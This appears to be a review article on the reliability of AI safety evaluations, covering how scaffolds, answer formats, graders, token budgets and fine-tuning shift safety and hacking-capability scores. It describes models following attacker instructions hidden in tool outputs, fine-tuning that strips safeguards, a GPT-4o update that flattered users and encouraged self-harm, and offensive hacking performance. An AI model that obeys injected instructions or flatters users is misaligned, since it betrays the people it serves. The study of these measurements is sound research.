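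The study used four benchmarks. BBQ consists of short passages about people from different social groups, each followed by a question about them. For passages that don't contain the answer, the safe reply is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. In the sycophancy benchmark, a user describes their views and then asks for an opinion, and an answer counts as safe if the model resists the pressure to agree. These three are multiple choice, so a program can read the chosen letter. The fourth benchmark combines 375 harmless prompts, which a model should answer, with 125 unsafe ones, which it should refuse. Another language model judges those replies.

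Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the analysis and a margin of two percentage points, within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. Gringras later replaced the original sycophancy questions in an addendum because they turned out to test facts about AI, but kept them as a control. The main statistical model also changed, and Gringras dropped all of Gemini's sycophancy results because the provider had served an older Gemini model. After all exclusions, 60,112 scored runs remained.

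Across the four benchmarks, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, well inside the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The near-zero result for ReAct is weak evidence about agents in general. ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. The scaffold called the model again only if the model used one of these tools, which happened in about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, ReAct amounted to a single call with different instructions.

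The multi-agent scaffold changed scores on some benchmarks by more than its average suggests. Its critic was instructed to look for bias, among other faults. On BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ questions, Gringras compared three chains that made the same four calls and differed only in their review instructions. Minimal instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. A few sentences of instructions in a scaffold can therefore affect accuracy more than its overall design.

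The 7.3-point drop also depends on the mix of questions. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, barely changed the sycophancy average, and raised the refusal benchmark score by 8.4. If each benchmark had equal weight, the drop would be just under 5 points. The gain on the refusal benchmark may not mean the models are safer, because three-quarters of its prompts are harmless. A scaffold that makes models more compliant can raise the score even if they also comply with more dangerous requests. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 refused 83.2% of unsafe prompts, down from 94.4%.

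### How map-reduce changes the question

Suppose a BBQ-style passage says that a retired man and a student both applied for an office job, and the question is which of them struggled with the computer. The options are the retired man, the student, and "can't be determined". The passage doesn't say, so the third option is correct.

In the first step of map-reduce, the model receives the whole question with its options and breaks it into smaller tasks. It might write one sub-question about what the passage says and another about which applicant is more likely to have trouble with computers.

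Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, then answer the sub-questions, and each worker is given only its own. The second worker gets neither the passage nor the list of options, so it has no indication that "can't be determined" was available, and its sub-question is practically a request for a stereotype.

A final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter. It could still pick the correct one, but its input now includes a written answer that favours the retired man. The benchmark records a multiple-choice answer, although the workers did much of the reasoning on open questions that were not in the benchmark.

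Gringras traced this loss in 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers such as "(A)" appeared in only 75 of the inputs to the first step because some questions never had options. They appeared in 8 of the 423 worker inputs, and again in 75 inputs to the final call.

To find out how much the missing options mattered, Gringras ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions again with the options attached to every worker's prompt:

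| Model | Safe answers out of 200, asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. These shares are imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.2 is about 4% to 67%), and the new prompts also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may have helped on its own. But the missing options probably explain a good part of the drop. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points on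 the same questions.

The result also comes from only one version of map-reduce. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, has a version in which workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's. An evaluation report that says only that the developer tested the model "with map-reduce" would leave out the most important detail, which is whether the workers saw the original question.

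### Multiple choice and open answers

If losing the options changes the answers, a test that never offers options should also give different scores. Gringras wrote 220 questions in two forms, one with options and one without, and gave both to five of the models, collecting 4,400 responses. Gringras fixed this design before collecting the data but treats the experiment as exploratory because the scaffold results prompted it.

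| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, excluding the control, which had only ten questions and an interval from −16 to +15 points. It also changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open answers. A buyer who wanted the less sycophantic model would choose differently depending on the format. This may be because a multiple-choice question displays the agreeable answer, while in an open question the model has to produce it.

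The main weakness of this comparison is that the two formats also had different graders. A program extracted the letters from the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the open ones. A lenient judge could produce part of the gap. A judge that was equally lenient everywhere should also have raised the MMLU score, but that score fell. However, the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it may have been lenient only on the safety questions. A second model reviewed 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but no human regraded the answers without knowing their source. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a difference between two whole procedures and does not claim that the models' underlying safety changed.

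A study's findings can be artifacts of how responses are graded. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by keywords. When Gringras had a language model judge the same responses, the two methods agreed only weakly, and four of five exploratory findings disappeared, reversed or shrank. For example, the estimated share of sub-questions that leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

### Opposite movements on the same questions

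On the 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average share of independent answers by only 0.4 points, but individual models changed much more. Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus gave independent answers more than four times as often as Llama 4 when asked directly, but only slightly more often under map-reduce.

The scaffold could have produced Llama 4's gain without improving its judgment. A model that nearly always sides with the user will disagree more often if the scaffold merely adds noise to its answers. Opus's decline needs another explanation, and Gringras tentatively suggests that Opus carried the user's views into its sub-questions. Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions in half of the questions, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Opus gave independent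 answers to 18.7% of the questions where this happened and 46.0% of the others. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so the explanation still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, as the main tool for building the test pipeline. Many small decisions about prompt wording and how answers were read could therefore favour Opus. All six models went through the same code. When Gringras repeated the analysis without Opus, the drop under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. One wouldn't expect Opus to decline sharply under map-reduce if the pipeline favoured it, but Gringras still asks for a replication with a pipeline that another model has helped to build.

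### What a reliability of 0.251 means

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single safety score would be if it combined all four benchmarks. The measure is a generalizability coefficient, which usually has the form

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{model}}{\sigma^2_{model} + \sigma^2_{error}}$$

The first term, σ²<sub>model</sub>, is the variance from lasting differences between models. The error term covers differences that depend on the test conditions, such as one model doing relatively well on bias questions and another on sycophancy. *G* ranges from 0, where differences between the combined scores would not carry over at all to other tests of the same kind, to 1, where they would carry over fully.

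Gringras estimates *G* at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If one model's combined score is 10 points above another's, the best estimate of the lasting difference is 2.5 points, but it would be 0 at the bottom of the interval and 8.8 at the top. With six models and four benchmarks, it isn't surprising that the data are compatible both with a combined score that is useless for comparing models and with one that is very good.

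The study therefore shows that nobody should base a release decision on this safety score without better evidence of its reliability, but not that a single safety score is worthless. A low *G* could also arise because the tests measure different properties, such as resistance to flattery and willingness to answer harmless questions, even if each is measured well. Even a *G* close to 1 would only mean that the tests agree with each other, and they could all be poor guides to harm.

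Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The 0.5% figure is easy to misread because it measures the average effect of each scaffold, in which opposite changes like those of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 largely cancel out.

### Errors and choices in eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Gringras compared procedures that all worked more or less as intended, but some of the variation in published benchmarks comes from mistakes. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, covering 48,662 questions and ten models. They found 15 recurring types of failure across all five stages of the pipeline, and every benchmark had at least two.

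The most striking error was in RedSage-Bench, which used a line break as its stop sequence, the text that ends a model's output. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its output ended at a line break in the middle of the reasoning. It returned nothing and scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues dropped the stop sequence, allowed enough room for the reasoning and removed the reasoning before marking. Together, these three changes raised the score to 85.9%.

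Another benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens (word fragments), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the grader marked the error messages as if they were answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% rather than zero because some of the messages contained the right letter. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. A third benchmark counted only the answers its grader could parse. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers qualified, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%.

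These are extreme cases, and the first two each affected one model out of ten. The size of the typical effect depended on the type of failure. The rules for extracting an answer from a response could change a score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3. Differences in the scoring rules for questions about who was behind an attack affected all ten models, with a median gap of 33.5 points.

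Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through one standard harness, which kept the same questions and correct answers but applied uniform rules for prompts, settings and marking. Nine models moved by three or more places on at least one benchmark. The correlation between old and new rankings is more informative, because each model had eight benchmarks on which it could move that far. The correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 on six benchmarks and was close to zero on SecEval. It was −0.47 on a set of 100 computer-security questions, meaning that models ranked higher in the old ranking tended to rank lower in the new one. On that set, all four models that developers had specialised for cybersecurity dropped by three to seven places.

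Average scores rose on all eight benchmarks, by 1.3 to 32.9 points. Judged by the new harness, the original pipelines tended to understate what the models could do. In a test of dangerous abilities, understating is the more worrying error, because a developer may take a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and analysis, so the results don't show that anyone has made that mistake with a model capable of serious attacks.

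The new rankings reflect both the harness's error repairs and choices that could reasonably have been made differently, so they aren't simply the correct rankings. For example, an evaluator can let a model write out its answer or compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer letter. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%, so the method determines which of the two ranks higher. Berriche and colleagues describe their choices as defensible but not unique.

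### When the scaffold does the work

In some tests of AI agents, the choice of model has no effect on the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent collects records from a simulated trade-statistics service that sometimes fails, repeats records and mixes in summary rows. Kimi and Claude, two leading models from different companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8.

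The scaffold was one cause. It retried failed requests, fetched every page, deleted duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. The benchmark was supposed to test these decisions, but the scaffold left the model little to do except fill in a template.

The scorer was the other cause. It checked whether the submission had the right form and matched its own description, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. An empty file with a tidy log still scored 0.648.

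Zhang and colleagues then varied both parts on one task with seven models. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical files, so they tied under the old scorer and also under a new one that compared the records with the correct answers. The models differed only when they had to do the work themselves:

| Model, without the scaffold's help | Original scorer | Comparison with correct records |
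|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The original scorer gave Llama more than half marks for submissions that contained no correct records, and it gave different scores to four models that had all done the task perfectly. Correcting only the scorer or only the scaffold would have left the benchmark misleading. The evidence comes from a single task with five runs per model, but there is little statistical doubt because the files were identical.

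Other benchmarks don't necessarily have both problems. Zhang and colleagues also examined τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, and a function-calling benchmark. Both scorers rejected the faulty answers they were given. On τ-bench, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of three models. But with 15 tasks per combination, these differences could be due to chance.

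The ranking of models also depends on how an evaluator combines repeated runs. In a larger test on five tasks, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's scored 0.787. GPT-5 would rank higher on a leaderboard of averages, while an evaluator worried about rare but serious failures would prefer Haiku.

### What a fixed procedure locks in

These experiments give evaluators a good reason to standardize the test procedure. If format alone can move a score by 20 points, two laboratories can't compare their results unless they use the same format.

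A fixed standard also makes whatever it contains, including its errors, a permanent part of every score. If all laboratories ran SecEval with its original five-token limit through the same service, they would all report 0.3% for GPT-5.4, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Disagreement between laboratories can prompt someone to look for an error, but a fixed test repeats the same error each time, so no disagreement arises.

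Deciding on a rule in advance has the same limitation. It stops researchers from choosing a convenient scorer afterwards, but it can also commit them to a bad one. Zhang and colleagues publicly committed to their original scorer before testing whether steadily increasing difficulties harm agents more than constant ones. Under that scorer, GPT-5 showed a small effect in the predicted direction, which counted as confirmation. The effect disappeared when they compared the records from the same runs with the correct records.

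AILuminate grades models against a reference model, but this can't cancel the effect of a test choice that lowers one model's score by 16.8 points and raises another's by 18.8.

Berriche and colleagues recommend storing the raw responses so that others can apply a different extraction or scoring rule without running the models again. This is only a partial remedy, because changing the prompt, the token limit or the scaffold produces new responses. Gringras proposes that evaluators report every safety benchmark in both formats and use at least one scaffold that splits up the question when testing models meant for use as agents. Readers would then see a range of scores, and if the range was wide, they would at least have reason not to rely on any single score.

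### Sensitivity and resemblance to real use

A buyer who sees only a range of scores can't tell which one to believe. Opus 4.6 gave independent answers to 49.0% of the sycophancy questions when asked directly, 32.2% under map-reduce, and 75.0% on a smaller set of open questions. The open format looks most like a conversation with a chatbot. But a company that uses a model to sort complaints into fixed categories is asking it something close to multiple-choice questions, and one that splits long documents among several workers may lose context much as map-reduce did.

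Choosing between the three figures requires knowing how often people use the model in each way and how it behaves when they do. None of these experiments measured that. They compared tests only with other tests, so they can show that the failure rate depends on the procedure, but not which result is closer to the rate in real use.

The version that reveals more about the model may be the less realistic one. When Zhang and colleagues removed the scaffold's help, large differences between models appeared, but some of them reflected work that the scaffold normally does. Llama, for example, could fetch most of the records with partial help, but submitted an empty file when it had to write them all out again. A customer who uses the original scaffold gets perfect records from all seven models on the task in the table, so the tied scores are accurate for that customer. Zhang and colleagues accept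 that a benchmark may keep such a scaffold if it presents the score as a result for the whole system.

Stable scores wouldn't prove that a test is realistic either, because every version may omit the same thing. All of Gringras's set-ups start from a single benchmark question, so they would all miss a failure that develops only over a long conversation.

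## Experiments that change the tools, compute or weights after the test

A developer usually tests a model before release and publishes the result once. After release, customers write better scaffolds, connect new tools, pay for longer runs and train the model further on their own data. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore reflect under-elicitation, meaning that the evaluators got less out of the model than users later will. Researchers can estimate the shortfall by repeating the test with more tools, more computing power or changed weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

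### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. The games are unrelated to safety, but they show unusually clearly how much a scaffold can change a result.

In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation that runs the benchmark published two scores for it on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, on the same semi-private set of games. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

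The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. Suppose Astra works out on move 12 that a switch shifts a wall, and plans three more moves to open a route. With the Standard harness, it has this plan on move 13 only if it wrote the plan in its notes. The Provider Adapter also passes along Astra's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter condenses it (compaction).

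ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort. Every run with the Provider Adapter cost less than every run with the Standard harness, so an evaluator can't assume that only well-funded users will get more out of a model than the test did.

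OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but scores in ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra changed in the same direction.

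Some press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW made the same comparison, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help, so the harness alone probably doesn't explain Astra's result, even allowing for the different set of games.

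ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. That interface may not handicap every model equally, since losing its reasoning may hurt a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. The Provider Adapter result better measures deployed capability. OpenAI says ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction, so most people who use Astra have these features. A customer whose own software discards the reasoning may get something closer to the Standard result.

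The choice would matter a great deal in a test of dangerous abilities. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, Astra would have scored below that threshold with the Standard harness and well above it with the settings in OpenAI's own products.

### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, which keeps tests affordable but may stop a model before it has finished. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular raised these limits on their private hacking exercises. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

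AISI warns, using hypothetical figures, that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. The actual runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, an attacker would pay about $33 per success. Evaluators pay much more in total because they have to run many tasks several times for each model.

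AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, converts success rates into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

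The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 4-hour one. Two months earlier, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the longest task in the set at 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably extrapolates beyond the tasks AISI had. AISI also reported then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

Low token budgets reduce performance most on long tasks. In data from AISI and the research nonprofit METR, the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, although individual tasks vary a lot. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all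 of them would have failed a test capped at 2.5 million.

The cap also affects how fast AI seems to improve, because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A pipeline with a fixed budget may therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last.

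### Where more computing power helps

Larger inference budgets may improve performance in hacking more than in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares hacking with other subjects by giving six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks and letting them submit new answers after a first attempt. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest commonly used budget.

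| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

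The two large averages are rough. Their spread was almost as large as the averages themselves, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The measured gain also depends on the starting token budget. AISI's reported gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks differs from the table because AISI measures from 1 million tokens. Many published tests of these skills already allow several times that amount, and by then most of the gain has occurred. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the small budget usually allowed, though McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different scaffold might still produce larger gains there.

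More attempts help most when a model can check whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it didn't. Even without that feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, although a real user might not know which one to trust. Attackers can often see whether they have broken into a system, but someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice usually can't check the answer, so results with feedback are a better guide to hacking than to bad advice.

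However, attackers can't always start again after a failed attempt. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out that a login page may lock an account after several failures, whereas a practice exercise can be restarted each time. They tested how much an attacker could raise a freely available model's success rate by changing the model, its scaffold or the number of attempts. With the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI processor and no outside help, the success rate on exercises from a competition for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to the original rate, so a rate of 50% would become more than 70%.

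### Further training after release

A company that fine-tunes a model on examples from its own field may weaken the model's safeguards, even if none of the examples is harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two widely used collections of ordinary questions and answers that included no questions about safety. They saved 150 versions during training, gave each one 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

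That share rose substantially for both models with both collections, but by an unpredictable amount. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times and changed only the random seed, which sets chance events such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one version of Meta's model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. Two companies that followed the same recipe with the same data could therefore end up with models that differ by about 40 of the 440 requests.

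Fraser and colleagues describe both models as already trained to follow instructions, but their paper links to versions that hadn't yet had this training. If they used those versions, some of the increase may come from the models having become better at answering any request. Earlier experiments they cite also support the general finding, because ordinary training data weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which had safety training.

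A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit changes to the model's tools, compute and weights, and can withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI withdrew one in April 2025, when it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make undoing them expensive.

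One proposed defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that some teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way, but that one version of the method was ineffective when tested on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They suspect that the details matter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed. In October 2026, AISI described such filtering in open-weight protein models as effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

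Claims that a model resists modification have depended on the exact training settings tested. A model that withstood one kind of further training may not withstand another, so developers who report resistance need to state which kinds they tried and how much computing power they used. These claims are becoming more important because open-weight models are catching up with closed ones on hacking tasks. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the most advanced closed ones on these tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025.

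### Standard effort or best effort

Evaluators can respond to this with a standard-effort or a best-effort test. A standard-effort test gives every model the same scaffold and budget. In a best-effort test, evaluators adapt the scaffold to the model and use a much larger budget to try to find out what a determined user could achieve.

AISI tracks progress in hacking with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says "understates what frontier models can do". The low limit makes models from different years comparable and keeps the tasks difficult enough to tell them apart, but it is increasingly out of date as tokens become cheaper. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for its simulated network attacks, and the best models were still improving at that limit.

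Best-effort tests are closer to the worst case, but their results are harder to compare. If one laboratory spends three months on a scaffold for its model and another spends a week, the difference in scores partly reflects how much work each laboratory did. Best-effort tests also don't establish a maximum, because someone may find a better scaffold the following month. McFadyen and colleagues used budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults and still call their results a conservative lower bound.

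ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result side by side. McFadyen and colleagues go further and recommend plotting every model's performance over the same wide range of budgets. Two models might both solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but with 50 million, one might solve 21% and the other 45%. The standard score would be a fair summary of the first model, but a developer who used it to argue that the second is harmless would be badly wrong. The curve also shows whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound.

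Publishing both results costs more, and both can still go out of date. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed one simulation, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts and had failed another, Cooling Tower. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

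The product around a model can also change within weeks. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on always-on agents that run on the same model to its safety report. A result is easier to use if it comes with its date, model version, scaffold and budget, so that readers can tell when it no longer describes the product they have.

### Higher capability and actual harm

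A more capable model does not necessarily cause more harm. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders who responded to the attack, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious security flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The same skills also help defenders, who use recent models to find flaws in their own systems.

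Compliance with unsafe requests isn't a direct measure of harm either. Fraser and colleagues rated how offensive the models' replies were when they complied with requests for hate speech. Further training on one of the collections made the Mistral model's replies more offensive on average. The offensiveness of the Meta model's replies changed less, although that model complied more often. The grader counted one of the Meta model's replies as compliance even though the text was essentially harmless.

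A best-effort test can show that an attack on a weakly defended company is feasible, but the expected harm also depends on how many people will try it and how many companies are weakly defended.

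## Audits of what safety scores cover and correlate with

No safety benchmark collects the data needed to estimate expected harm, so researchers usually start with easier checks. They compare a benchmark's scores with those of other tests, or its contents with a list of what it should contain. These comparisons are meant to show whether tests of the same property agree, whether a safety score mostly tracks something else, such as general capability, and which harms the benchmark leaves out.

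If two safety tests rank the same models differently, a buyer can't treat either result as a measure of a model's safety in general. Even tests that agree may predict harm poorly.

### Three agent-safety tests of the same 18 models

Developers choosing a model for an agent may compare candidates on a single safety benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether the choice of benchmark matters. They ran the official code of several benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025, and 18 models completed all three main benchmarks.

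In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely. InjecAgent measures how often a model follows an attacker's instructions hidden in the text that a tool returns. AgentHarm gives a model harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. The table shows five of the 18 models, with higher scores meaning safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that each model recognised as harmless.

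| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 (15th) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.81 (2nd) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The rankings hardly changed when Wang and colleagues resampled the test items, so an unlucky choice of items probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

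The tests may disagree because they measure different behaviours. Someone who spots every phishing email might still help a friend commit fraud, so a test of the first trait can be valid without predicting the second. But reporting either test's result as "safety" would be a mistake.

Scoring rules add to the disagreement. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models, may rank first partly because it attempts harmful tasks and fails. On InjecAgent, 184 of the model's 300 responses were unusable, and its score of 0.32 covers only the other 116. The score would be 0.74 if all the unusable responses counted as safe and 0.12 if they all counted as successful attacks.

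A program can also game R-Judge's official score by always answering "unsafe". The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. Such a program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

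Small samples can also produce convincing patterns by chance. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation disappeared with 18 models, and a quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

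### Safety scores and general capability

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can present gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues raised this concern in *Safetywashing* (2024). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 critiques of benchmarks, cites that paper as evidence that safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability.

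A safety score that correlates with capability can still be accurate, because a more capable model may be better at noticing danger. But a buyer learns little from that score beyond what a general-knowledge test would show. The score could also mislead, since a capable model that complies with a dangerous request can do more damage.

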